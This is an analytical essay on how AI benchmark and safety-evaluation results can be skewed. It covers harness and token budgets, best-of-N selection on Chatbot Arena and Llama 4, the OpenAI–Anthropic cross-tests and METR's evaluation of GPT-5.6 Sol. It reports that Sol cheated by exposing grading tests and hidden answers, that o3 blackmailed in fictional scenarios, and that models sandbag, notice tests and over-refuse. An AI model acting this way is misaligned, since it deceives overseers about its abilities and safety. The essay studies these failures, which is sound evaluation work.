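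OpenAI had argued for the adapter's features before Astra came out. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's surprise at GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the record grew too long. With both problems fixed, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The advice to use these settings favours OpenAI's products, but customers can use the settings too, so the higher score is relevant to anyone who wants to know what those customers can do. OpenAI looked for a fault in the harness after a disappointing benchmark score. A company has less reason to do that after a low score on a danger test.

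### Larger budgets in tests of hacking ability

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has directly measured how token budget affects a dangerous ability. For *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, it had models attack simulated computer networks, one of which takes 32 steps to compromise fully. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. An operator could get this gain without special skill by paying for more tokens.

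The 59% appears to be a relative increase. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens, and a 59% gain would bring that to about 15.6. Each tenfold increase in the token budget added roughly the same number of steps. A tester who stopped at 10 million tokens could accurately report an average of 9.8 steps, but could not conclude that the model was unable to complete more.

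A fixed token budget hides the most serious abilities first, because long tasks use more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and reports that no model finished it with less than 30 million tokens. It also estimates the length of hacking task, measured in human working time, that a leading model completes 80% of the time. The estimate was roughly two hours at 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours at 50 million.

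More tokens don't always help. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested models on mathematics, programming and medicine, and drew on AISI's hacking results. Scores on FrontierMath kept rising well beyond the usual budgets, while AISI notes that every model levelled off within the usual budget on HealthBench, a medical test. A flat curve is better evidence of a limit than one low score, but it isn't proof, as McFadyen and colleagues warn that a cap on the number of turns, a timeout or poor handling of long conversations can also flatten the curve.

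Their experiments also varied the feedback the model received. It could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and in some runs it received feedback on whether each one was correct. Such feedback would be generous in a mathematics exam, but it is fairly realistic for hacking, since an attacker usually finds out whether a stolen password works.

AISI's testing of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview shows why testers should word a failure carefully. The model could not complete a simulated attack on industrial equipment, but AISI wrote that this did not necessarily mean it was bad at such attacks, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office systems on the way. McFadyen and colleagues report that a newer checkpoint later completed both of AISI's simulated networks. This does not prove that the earlier checkpoint could have succeeded, but anyone who had used its failure to rule out the ability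 in later versions would have been wrong.

### Matching the harness to the claim

OpenAI has since published advice that addresses much of this. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (29 May 2026) recommends a different setup for each kind of claim.

| Claim | Recommended setup | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| A system can do a certain kind of task | The strongest credible harness, with the tools and budget a capable user would reasonably have | Harness, tools, effort, tokens, time and cost, and why the setup is a fair stand-in |
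| One system is better than another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared harness or a fixed set chosen in advance | The shared conditions, cost and known limitations |
| Safeguards withstand attack | The strongest credible attack for the kind of adversary in question | The safeguards tested, attack strategy, harness and effort |

By this standard, both o3 scores could be sound. OpenAI's 25.2% was a claim about what o3 could do with a lot of help, and Epoch's 10% could be compared with the scores of other models tested in the same way. But OpenAI's chart also compared the 25.2% with the 2% of earlier models, and that comparison would have required the same harness and budget for both.

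A company needs the first setup in the table even to claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, OpenAI wants the report to call it a lower bound. It also suggests reporting the expected cost of each success. If an attack works in one attempt out of 20 and each attempt costs $80, the 5% success rate sounds low, but a success costs $1,600 on average, which many criminals could afford.

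The same reasoning applies to safeguards. In AISI's test of GPT-5.5, experts found a jailbreak that worked on all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to build a harness that applied the jailbreak automatically across long conversations. A test in which people typed in known jailbreaks one at a time would support a claim only about attackers who do the same.

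This advice is more credible than OpenAI's recommendation for ARC-AGI-3, because in a danger test a stronger harness can only make a model harder to release. But it leaves a lot to the tester's judgement, such as which attacks count as credible, and it lets companies withhold details for security or confidentiality. OpenAI also doesn't settle how to choose a harness for testing a model's tendencies, such as whether it will deceive users. A harness that lets a model work for longer may change how the model misbehaves as well as what it can do, so the strongest harness for measuring ability is not necessarily right for measuring behaviour.

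## Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena: 27 private versions before release

A company can also improve a published score by testing many versions of a model and publishing only one result. The best-documented example comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare language models' answers. Meta apparently tested 27 unreleased models there in the months before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. The Arena measures which answers people prefer, not safety, but companies can select among safety results in the same way, and luck affects those results more when the tests are small.

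### How votes become a rating

In a Chatbot Arena "battle," a visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for one answer or declares a tie. University researchers started the project in 2023 as LMSYS, and it later became LMArena and then Arena. Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by the Arena's scores.

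The Arena rates models with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that also ranks players in sports and games. It uses this method rather than each model's share of wins because some models meet weaker opponents than others. The method gives each model a rating *R* and assumes that model A beats model B with probability 1/(1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400)). Two models with equal ratings each win half the time. A model with a 100-point lead wins 64% of battles, and one with a 400-point lead wins 91%. The software finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. It can therefore rank two models that have never met, as long as a chain of battles through other models links them.

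After *n* votes comparing a model with opponents of similar strength, the standard error of its rating is about 347/√*n* points. That is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

### Finding the private versions

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues studied records of about two million battles and the ratings of 243 models from 42 providers. The Arena removes battles with unreleased models before it publishes its data, so the researchers had to find those models themselves. Between January and March 2025, they collected 5,864 battles with a script that asked both models, "Who are you?" The Arena discards votes when a model reveals its identity, so this should not have affected the ratings.

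The researchers attributed 27 unreleased models on the main leaderboard to Meta, ten to Google and seven to Amazon, based on the models' own answers. The answers from another 14 did not reveal their makers. The researchers found 16 more Meta models on a separate leaderboard for questions about images.

The count of 27 is an estimate because it relies on models' answers about who made them, which can be wrong. For instance, some of the Arena's own experimental systems identified themselves as ChatGPT. About half of the 27 identifications are based on more than 20 answers each, but seven are based on four or fewer.

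Singh and colleagues did not see the scores of these private models. Their evidence shows that Meta could have picked the best of 27 results, but not whether it did or how much it would have gained. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes with Meta and enters its own models in the Arena.

### What the best of 27 gains

Suppose a company enters 27 identical copies of one model. Chance puts some ratings above the true value and others below it. On average, the highest of the 27 is about 2.0 standard errors too high. With 3,000 votes per copy, that is roughly 13 points, enough to suggest that the model would win 51.9% of battles against an equal opponent. (Singh and colleagues use an approximation, √(2 ln *N*) for *N* entries, that gives 2.6 standard errors and overstates the gain.)

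In practice the versions differ in quality, so the company gains more by choosing the best-rated one, and part of that gain is real. Let σ_true be the standard deviation of the versions' true ratings and σ_noise the standard error of each measured rating. The best measured rating is then about 2.0 × √(σ_true² + σ_noise²) above the average version, and the real share of that lead is σ_true²/(σ_true² + σ_noise²). If σ_true is 20 points, an example value from Singh and colleagues, the best-rated version appears 42 points better than average. About 38 of those points are real and four are luck.

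Singh and colleagues simulated this kind of selection with a family of models whose average rating was 1,200. Testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points. (A summary box in the paper gives about 100 points for ten versions, which conflicts with the main text and the appendix.) The result depends heavily on how much the simulated versions differ in quality, a value the researchers had to choose.

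They also entered real Cohere models. Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a 95% confidence interval of about 20 points either side, so chance could easily produce a 17-point gap. Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. That gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so the versions probably did differ in quality. But one pair of Cohere models is weak evidence of how much Meta's versions differed.

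Private testing also gives a company more of the prompts that visitors type. Cohere's share of these prompts rose from 5.9% with one version to 19.4% with three. To measure the effect of such data, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a small model with and without it. They tested the results against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, which uses a language model to judge answers to a fixed set of 500 difficult Arena prompts. The win rate was 23.5% without Arena data and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the training mix. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, did not improve.

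### The operators' reply

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that the original simulation drew scores from a bell curve of arbitrary width. It estimated that testing 50 versions raises the best score by only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this bias disappears as new visitors vote. It pointed out that the identical copies' scores agreed within their margins of error. It also rejected the training result as evidence about the Arena because ArenaHard uses no human votes.

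The 11-point estimate, which covers only the gain from luck, is close to the roughly 14 points calculated for 50 identical copies. LMArena does not consider the rest of the gain a distortion, because it sees helping developers find their best model as part of a benchmark's purpose.

This is a reasonable view for someone choosing a model to use, because the selected version does appeal more to Arena voters. It is less convincing for someone comparing companies, because a rival that entered only one version might have gained as much by trying 27. A version can also win votes for qualities that matter little elsewhere, such as a cheerful tone.

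Singh and colleagues' revisions to the paper answer some of these objections. They now give margins of error for their own submissions, simulate actual battles and treat the case of identical copies separately. They accept that the bias disappears as votes accumulate when the copies are identical, but maintain that a company whose versions differ keeps an advantage however many people vote, which follows from the formula above.

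The two sides also disagree about whether the practice was secret. Singh and colleagues call it an undisclosed policy that benefited a few large companies, and they found no private models from academic labs. LMArena replied that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. The 2024 rules (LMSYS, 2024) limited the leaderboard to models that outsiders could use. But LMArena also promised that future rules would "explicitly state" that every developer may test several versions, which suggests the existing rules had not made this clear. A later edition of the rules, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, includes this statement.

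### The Maverick that Meta did not release

Meta's advertised Arena score for Llama 4 also came from a different model than the ones people could download, which would have been a problem even if Meta had tested only one version. In its launch announcement, quoted in Willison's *llama 4*, Meta advertised a score of 1,417 for "an experimental chat version" of Maverick, one of the two Llama 4 models it released. That version ranked second. The downloadable Maverick ranked 32nd once the Arena had tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

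The Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, which show long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. When the Arena adjusted its ratings for length and formatting, the experimental version fell from second to fifth place, so presentation accounted for some of its success. The drop to 32nd place may overstate the difference in quality, because many models on the leaderboard have nearly the same score, as The Decoder notes.

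The Arena's operators wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this model "to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the Arena did not forbid customised versions and that Meta had put the word "Experimental" in the model's name. However, Meta did not tell readers that the score was for a different model from the one they could download.

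The code names that Singh and colleagues collected do not show whether the experimental Maverick was one of the 27 private versions. If it was, its score may also have been partly due to luck. But even a perfectly accurate score for that version would have been weak evidence about the model Meta released.

### The Arena's rules in 2026

The Arena has since changed its rules, and the new rules address most of the Maverick problem. A developer can launch a model on the site and have its score listed before the model is generally available. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the developer must then publicly promise to release the model within two weeks and confirm in writing that the released model will be identical. If the Arena finds a difference, it removes the model until it can test the public version. A developer also cannot stop a test of a public model once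 it has begun, even if the early results are poor.

Developers can still test several unreleased versions under code names and withdraw any of them. The Arena shares the results only with the developer. Neither this edition nor the newer text in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires anyone to publish the number of versions tested or their scores. Singh and colleagues had recommended that the Arena publish every score permanently and limit developers to, for example, three private versions at a time.

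If a developer releases a model after testing it privately, the Arena marks the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. In 2025 the operators planned to mark scores this way only when a developer tested more than ten models in parallel, and to remove the mark after 2,000 new votes. The current rule applies to every privately tested model but doesn't specify how many new votes are needed.

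If the Arena combines new votes with the old ones, the bias from luck shrinks only gradually. A score that is 13 points too high after 3,000 votes would still be about eight points too high after another 2,000. If the Arena discarded the old votes, the bias would disappear immediately, although the score would have a larger margin of error at first. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, the Arena did discard old votes in July 2026, when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on several leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onward.

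These rules may soon matter for safety claims too. On 8 October 2026 the Arena introduced an Alignment Index, which ranks models by how reliably they behave as agents. It counts failures such as taking unauthorised actions and falsely claiming to have finished a task. If developers can privately compare several versions on this index, readers will need to treat the best result with the same caution as a preference score.

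### Choosing among safety runs

Suppose a model breaks a safety rule on 5% of the requests it might receive. The company tests it on 200 prompts and passes it if it breaks the rule on at most 3% of them, or six prompts. The model will break the rule on ten prompts on average, and the chance of six or fewer is 12.4%, so it usually fails, as it should.

If each run has a 12.4% chance of passing and the company runs the test ten times, the chance that at least one run passes is 1 − (1 − 0.124)^10, or 73%. With 27 runs it is 97%. The best of ten runs would typically show a rate of about 2.6%, roughly half the true rate. A company that stopped at the first pass would need about eight runs on average.

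These figures assume that the runs are independent and that each answer has the same 5% chance of breaking the rule, as would be the case if the company drew new prompts at random for every run. Companies more often reuse the same prompts, which usually makes the results vary less. If the model always breaks the rule on ten of the 200 prompts and never on the others, every run has a 5% failure rate, and repeating the test will never produce a pass.

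Most real tests probably fall between these extremes. Suppose the model always fails on five prompts and has a 2.6% chance of failing on each of the other 195. Its average failure rate is still 5%, but a single run passes 3.9% of the time, and the chance of at least one pass in ten runs is 33%. The experiments with repeated harmful requests described earlier suggest a similar mixture, since the models gave the same kind of response every time to most requests and gave varying responses to the rest.

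A company testing a model's hacking ability could likewise publish only the lowest of ten scores and accurately describe it as the result of a complete evaluation.

### Three practices and their remedies

A company can get the same inflated score by picking its best run, picking its best version or testing a version it never releases to customers, and each practice needs a different disclosure.

| Practice | What makes the score look good | What the company needs to disclose |
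|---|---|---|
| It runs one model several times and publishes the best run | Luck only | The number of runs and all their results |
| It tests several versions, then releases the best one with its score | Partly a better model, partly luck | The number of versions and all their scores, plus a new test of the chosen version |
| It publishes the score of one version and releases another | A difference between the models | The exact version tested, plus a test of the released version |

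Picking the best run doesn't give the customer a better model, because the model is the same in every run. If the company publishes all ten results, a reader can average them and get a figure close to 5%. Even publishing only the number of runs would help, since a reader who knows that 2.6% was the best of ten can estimate how much of that result is due to luck.

Choosing the safest of several versions is good practice, but the test score used to choose it will usually make it look safer than it is. Suppose a company has 27 versions whose true failure rates average 5%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. It runs the 200-prompt test once on each version, with a standard error of about 1.5 points. The version with the best score will show a failure rate of about 1.3%, but its true rate will be about 3.9%. Its true rate is therefore about 1.1 points below the average, while its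 measured rate is 3.7 points below.

Luck accounts for about 70% of the apparent improvement in this example, compared with about 10% in the Arena example, because this test is smaller. When failures are rare and there are only 200 prompts, the noise can easily be larger than the real differences between versions. The Arena example has 3,000 votes per version, which is enough for real differences in quality to outweigh the noise.

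The company can correct this by testing the chosen version again on new prompts and publishing the result, whatever it is. Some versions will happen to handle the original 200 prompts unusually well, and reusing them would preserve that advantage. The Arena has less of this problem because its visitors keep writing new prompts, although some recur.

Statistical corrections cannot fix a score that comes from the wrong version of a model. Even if Meta had run the experimental Maverick ten times and published every result, those results would have been for a model that customers could not download. OpenAI's first system card for o1 had a similar weakness because many of its tests for dangerous capabilities used an earlier checkpoint, although nothing suggests that OpenAI chose that checkpoint for its low scores.

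A company can combine all three practices. It might test 27 versions several times each, advertise the best single result and then release a version it has fine-tuned further. If the company named only the tested version, readers would not see the discarded runs. Even if it also published every run, they would not know how the later training changed the model.

### Evidence from safety results

There seems to be no well-documented public case of a company repeating a safety evaluation and publishing only the most reassuring run. The available evidence is mostly about gaps in what companies report, and those gaps could have innocent explanations.

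Some of these gaps are omitted results. For example, OpenAI did not publish danger-test scores from both checkpoints of o1, but this does not show that it hid a bad result.

Companies can also review results selectively. Reviewers lowered all eight High ratings in OpenAI's nuclear and radiological tests of o3-mini. They may have been right, and OpenAI reported the change. But if they rechecked only those ratings, they could catch errors that made the model look dangerous but not errors that made it look safe. A fairer check would also include a random sample of the ratings below High and hide the original ratings from the reviewers.

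A company can easily publish only the transcripts that make its model look good. Three conversations in which a model refuses to help with a weapon show that it can refuse, but not how often it does. Anthropic selected transcripts at random in its check for Claude Opus 4.6, which prevents anyone from picking the favourable ones. Outsiders still have to trust the company to draw the sample and report what it found.

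The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that companies don't select their safety results. Singh and colleagues could detect Meta's private models because Meta tested them on a public website, where anyone could ask a model who had made it. Companies run most safety tests on their own computers. If a company ran a test ten times and deleted nine results, its system card could look exactly like that of a company that ran the test once.

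This uncertainty makes even an honest result less informative. A model that breaks the rule on 2% of requests would pass a single run of the 200-prompt test 89% of the time, and a model that breaks it on 5% would pass 12.4% of the time. If the company is known to have run the test once, a pass is therefore about seven times as likely for the safer model. If the company ran the test ten times and published any pass, the safer model would almost certainly pass and the other would pass 73% of the time, so the ratio would fall to about 1.4. A reader who doesn't know the number of runs can't tell which ratio applies.

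## Two outside evaluations: the OpenAI–Anthropic exchange and METR on GPT-5.6 Sol

When outsiders run a safety test, the developer can't discard the runs it dislikes. But the outsiders still have to choose tasks, a harness and scoring rules, and the developer may limit what they can test and publish. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shortly before its release, and changing one scoring rule changed METR's estimate of the model's ability by a factor of more than 20.

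### Each company tests the other's models

Anthropic ran its own tests of harmful behaviour on OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI ran its tests on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies used public APIs, so they tested the models without the extra instructions and filters of products such as ChatGPT. Each company also relaxed some of the filters around its own models that would have interfered with the other's tests.

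*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exchange. In its main test, a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4 acted as an auditor that played the user and invented the situation. The scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. Another copy of Opus 4 judged the transcripts, usually without being told which model had produced them.

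GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with clearly harmful requests, such as those for recipes for improvised bombs, when the system prompt encouraged it. o3 was about as cautious as Claude Sonnet 4, but it wrongly refused in about 4% of conversations, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. In a separate set of fictional scenarios, o3 used blackmail in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%. Anthropic had to modify the scenarios for these two models, so their rates are not comparable with those of the other models.

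OpenAI (2025) found a large difference in how often the models declined to answer factual questions. With web browsing switched off, the Claude models refused as many as 70% of them and so made few false statements. On questions about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers but also made more errors. The Claude models would therefore rank above o3 on a count of errors but below it on a count of correct answers.

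The automatic grader also affected the results. On a version of the StrongReject jailbreak test, with 60 questions in about 20 variations each, the Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff read many of the failures and concluded that most of this gap came from grading errors. In one case, a landlord who disliked elderly and disabled people asked what he could tell them instead of the truth. Sonnet 4 refused and passed. Opus 4 listed lawful criteria for choosing tenants, and the grader marked this as a failure.

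OpenAI also ran 13 tasks that tempt a model to deceive, 100 times each. In one, an agent can get access to a powerful tool only by promising not to use it. o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of deception overall.

Both companies warned against precise comparisons, with good reason. Anthropic had built its harness for Claude, and it passed tool commands as plain text instead of using OpenAI's mechanism. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of transcripts. The harness also discarded the models' hidden reasoning between turns, and OpenAI later identified the same practice as a flaw in the ARC-AGI-3 harness. These problems matter most for Anthropic's test of whether a model can carry out sabotage without a monitor noticing. The Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's, but Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the harness.

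The choice of prompts probably had the opposite effect, making some tests harder on each company's own models than on the other's. OpenAI's testers had found some of their prompts by attacking OpenAI's models, then reused them on Claude, which may have different weaknesses. Anthropic had designed its blackmail scenarios around problems it knew from Claude.

### What an outsider could rerun

Anthropic has worked to release much of its test material, and it later published Petri, an open-source tool for automated audits of this kind. OpenAI published detailed results and many example conversations, but its report is less useful for repeating the tests.

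| Test | What an outsider can use | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's main audit | Petri, which works in a similar way | The helpful-only Opus 4 that acted as auditor |
| Anthropic's second audit, with 50 investigations of each model | The scoring prompt and very similar instructions; the auditor was the public Claude Sonnet 4 | Little, if Sonnet 4 is still available |
| Anthropic's blackmail and sabotage tests | Anthropic's released materials, including a record of the changes for o3 and o4-mini | The exact setup for the sabotage test |
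| OpenAI's deception tasks | Descriptions of several of the 13 tasks | The complete tasks |

An ordinary customer would also face the filters that the companies relaxed for each other. She would need the same six models, which are now more than a year old and may not all be available. When METR (2026) moved to a new set of tasks in January, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer publicly available. If any of the six is unavailable, she can still run the released tests on a newer model, but the result won't confirm or refute the 2025 figures.

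### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI gave METR much better access to GPT-5.6 Sol than to o1, for which METR tested an earlier checkpoint. This time METR received the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, which presumably lacked some safeguards, and it could read the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also shared a guide to setting up its Codex harness, its updated answers to a METR questionnaire about risk, other benchmark scores, and information about incidents inside the company.

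METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the test, which has over a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled people to do most of them and records how long they take. The model then attempts each task six times.

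METR fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person *t* hours, the model's chance of success is 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *b* determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. The chance is 50% when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. A two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks the model can manage, not how long it works. Models usually finish much faster than people.

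This was hard to measure because GPT-5.6 Sol cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same type of harness. The estimate depended on how METR counted the attempts in which Sol cheated.

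| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A modest change in the success rate on long tasks can change the horizon a lot. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the tester leaves those attempts out and 70% if they count as successes. With *b* at 0.5, these rates give horizons of about 7, 28 and 87 hours.

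METR did not consider any of its three estimates robust, because each way of handling cheating attempts has a serious flaw. Counting an attempt as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, but nobody observed whether it could. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do, and produces an estimate far above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR considers its current tasks unreliable. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several informative long tasks, and the upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

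METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI, which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of existing models. The conclusion seems reasonable, but it is less independent than METR's own measurements. An outsider would need OpenAI's scores as well as the records of METR's runs to check it.

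### How scoring rules can select a result

A cheating rule has also changed a published estimate. According to OpenAI, METR's first analysis of GPT-5.4 gave a time horizon of roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from cheating, and the estimate from the same runs fell to about 6 hours.

Scoring rules can therefore affect a result as much as choosing among runs. In the earlier 200-prompt example, publishing the best of ten runs roughly halved the apparent failure rate. The review of GPT-5.4 had an effect of about that size, and the choice of rule for Sol changed the estimate about 24-fold. A company that wanted a low estimate could get one without hiding any runs, by choosing a strict definition of cheating after seeing the results.

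Rejecting successes because of cheating can only lower the estimate of a model's ability, which makes the model look safer. A tester should therefore look equally hard for failures that don't reflect the model's ability. METR does some of this by trying its harness on a small set of tasks first, fixing spurious failures and checking whether the model had enough tokens. To find cheating, it flags suspicious runs using language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the flagged runs, and any cheating that METR misses counts as a success.

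A good remedy is to publish the result under every reasonable rule, as METR did for Sol. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reported all three figures along with METR's warning. If METR had published only the 11.3 hours, readers would not have known how much the estimate depended on how cheating was treated. METR's existing standard method also helped, because it left METR less freedom to pick a headline figure afterwards.

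Three rules for cheating, two for refusals and two for runs that hit the token limit produce 12 possible results. A tester can publish all 12 in a table, or release the outcome of every run with labels for cheating, refusals and token limits so that readers can apply their own rules. METR publishes analysis code and data for its public time-horizon estimates, so readers can check the calculations. But they would need the full transcripts to judge whether a run involved cheating, and some of METR's tasks are private.

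### Who approves publication

METR evaluated Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve its post. METR understood informally that these teams would check only for confidential information and intellectual property. It says it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But it acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". An earlier METR report, on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, describes the same approval requirement.

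OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's agreements with outside testers. One excerpt requires testers to submit research publications for written approval, and treats the outputs of any model version as confidential if that version is not public on the planned publication date. If METR's agreement has the same terms, the confidentiality rule would have stopped applying to results from the final checkpoint when OpenAI released Sol, but it could still cover results from the railfree version. An evaluator's most informative results about dangerous abilities may therefore be the hardest to publish. Another excerpt lifts confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets.

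OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors or subsidise their use of its models, and some decline. It says payment never depends on the results. This removes a direct reward for a favourable finding, although an assessor may still want to be invited back.

A right to approve reports lets a company choose which ones are published. If it approved nine evaluations and blocked a tenth, the nine could all be accurate and still give a misleading picture. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this to METR. Companies do have good reasons to review reports for secrets, and METR calls such reviews very reasonable. A narrower contract could let the company remove specific secrets but not block a conclusion, and let the evaluator disclose that the company had removed something.

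METR's own publication policy also leaves gaps, and METR warns that its list of time horizons is incomplete. It publishes a model's time horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it trusts. In May 2026 the list had no estimate for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, among others. METR went further than this policy requires in its post on Sol, where it published three estimates it did not trust and explained why.

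### Models that notice the test

A test result may not describe how a model behaves in ordinary use, even if every evaluator can reproduce it. One reason is evaluation awareness, which means that a model recognises, or appears to recognise, that it is being tested. If the model then behaves better than it otherwise would, the test underestimates the risk.

Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would do badly on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. It told the model that high scores might lead developers to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. According to OpenAI, the model still answered 100% of the questions correctly on two tests and 99.6% on a third. But its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected its alignment was being tested in 52% of samples where it had a reason to underperform, and in none of the samples where it had no such reason.

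The high scores are still evidence against sandbagging. If each sample was one question, the model showed no clear sign of suspicion on 48% of the questions in the third test. Even if all the wrong answers came from those questions, the model would have got only about 0.8% of them wrong. But a model can suspect a test without writing it down, which weakens this argument.

The same problem makes a decline in awareness hard to interpret. Forkast reports that Apollo found stated awareness of being tested in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint. Sol may have noticed fewer tests, or it may have mentioned them less often. METR observed substantial reasoning about the test environment in Sol. Apollo Research's own summary, *Scheming research*, reports finding no evidence that Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models,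 which also sometimes notice tests.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can make the test nearly useless. A forum post by Ivanov says that Apollo gave this awareness as a reason it couldn't properly assess Claude Opus 4.6's alignment. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models also showed it in the companies' 2025 exchange. When o3 recognised that a programming task was impossible, it reasoned that the task was "likely a honeypot", meaning a trap to see whether it would cheat.

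More runs don't solve this problem. Suppose a model breaks a rule 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 6% of the time when it doesn't, and it recognises half of the test prompts. Its measured failure rate will be about 3.5%. Repeating the test with the same prompts and settings will give about the same figure, but the rate in ordinary use will be 6% if the model never suspects a test there. Artificial scenarios can also overstate the failure rate. Both companies designed the tests in their exchange to provoke bad behaviour, and neither claimed to have measured how often it happens in real use.

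An evaluator needs the model's raw reasoning to look for awareness directly, and METR and Apollo have used it in evaluations of OpenAI's models since GPT-5. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's cheating and attempts to hide misbehaviour were easy to see, because this suggested OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. It would worry more if a future model showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, since the model might have learned to hide them. METR thinks outsiders cannot rule this out with ordinary tests before release. They would need deep access to a company's internal systems, which the 2026 agreements for evaluators working inside companies may provide.

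### Researchers without an agreement

Most researchers have no agreement with a developer and test its models as ordinary customers. They don't need a company's approval to publish, but they can lose their accounts for doing the research. According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), leading companies' terms of use prohibited much independent safety research, including jailbreaking ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to assess threats to national security. Companies often suspended researchers who reported flaws, and the terms exposed researchers to possible legal action.

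Many of these companies had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour, a commitment to protect people who test AI systems in good faith. Researchers who look for security flaws in ordinary software already have such protections, including voluntary promises from companies and safeguards from the US Department of Justice. In its February 2025 brief, Stanford HAI said that none of the seven AI developers it had reviewed offered comprehensive protection. It urged policymakers to prioritise the safe harbour, which was still only a proposal.

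Companies can struggle to tell a researcher testing safeguards from a criminal trying to get around them, because both may send exactly the same prompts. A safe harbour therefore needs some way to establish good faith, such as registering in advance or reporting flaws to the company before publishing them. But if the company alone decided who qualified for registration, researchers could again need its permission.

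Even a large company can lose access to a competitor's models. In August 2025, the month OpenAI and Anthropic published their joint exercise, Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that the reason was OpenAI's alleged breach of Anthropic's terms while developing new GPT models. The dispute was not about safety testing, but an academic researcher who loses an account has much less bargaining power than OpenAI.

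A safe harbour would not give that researcher access to a model without guardrails, the raw reasoning or an unreleased checkpoint. She could still get a forbidden answer from the public product and publish it without asking the company to approve her conclusions.

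## What laws and reporting standards require

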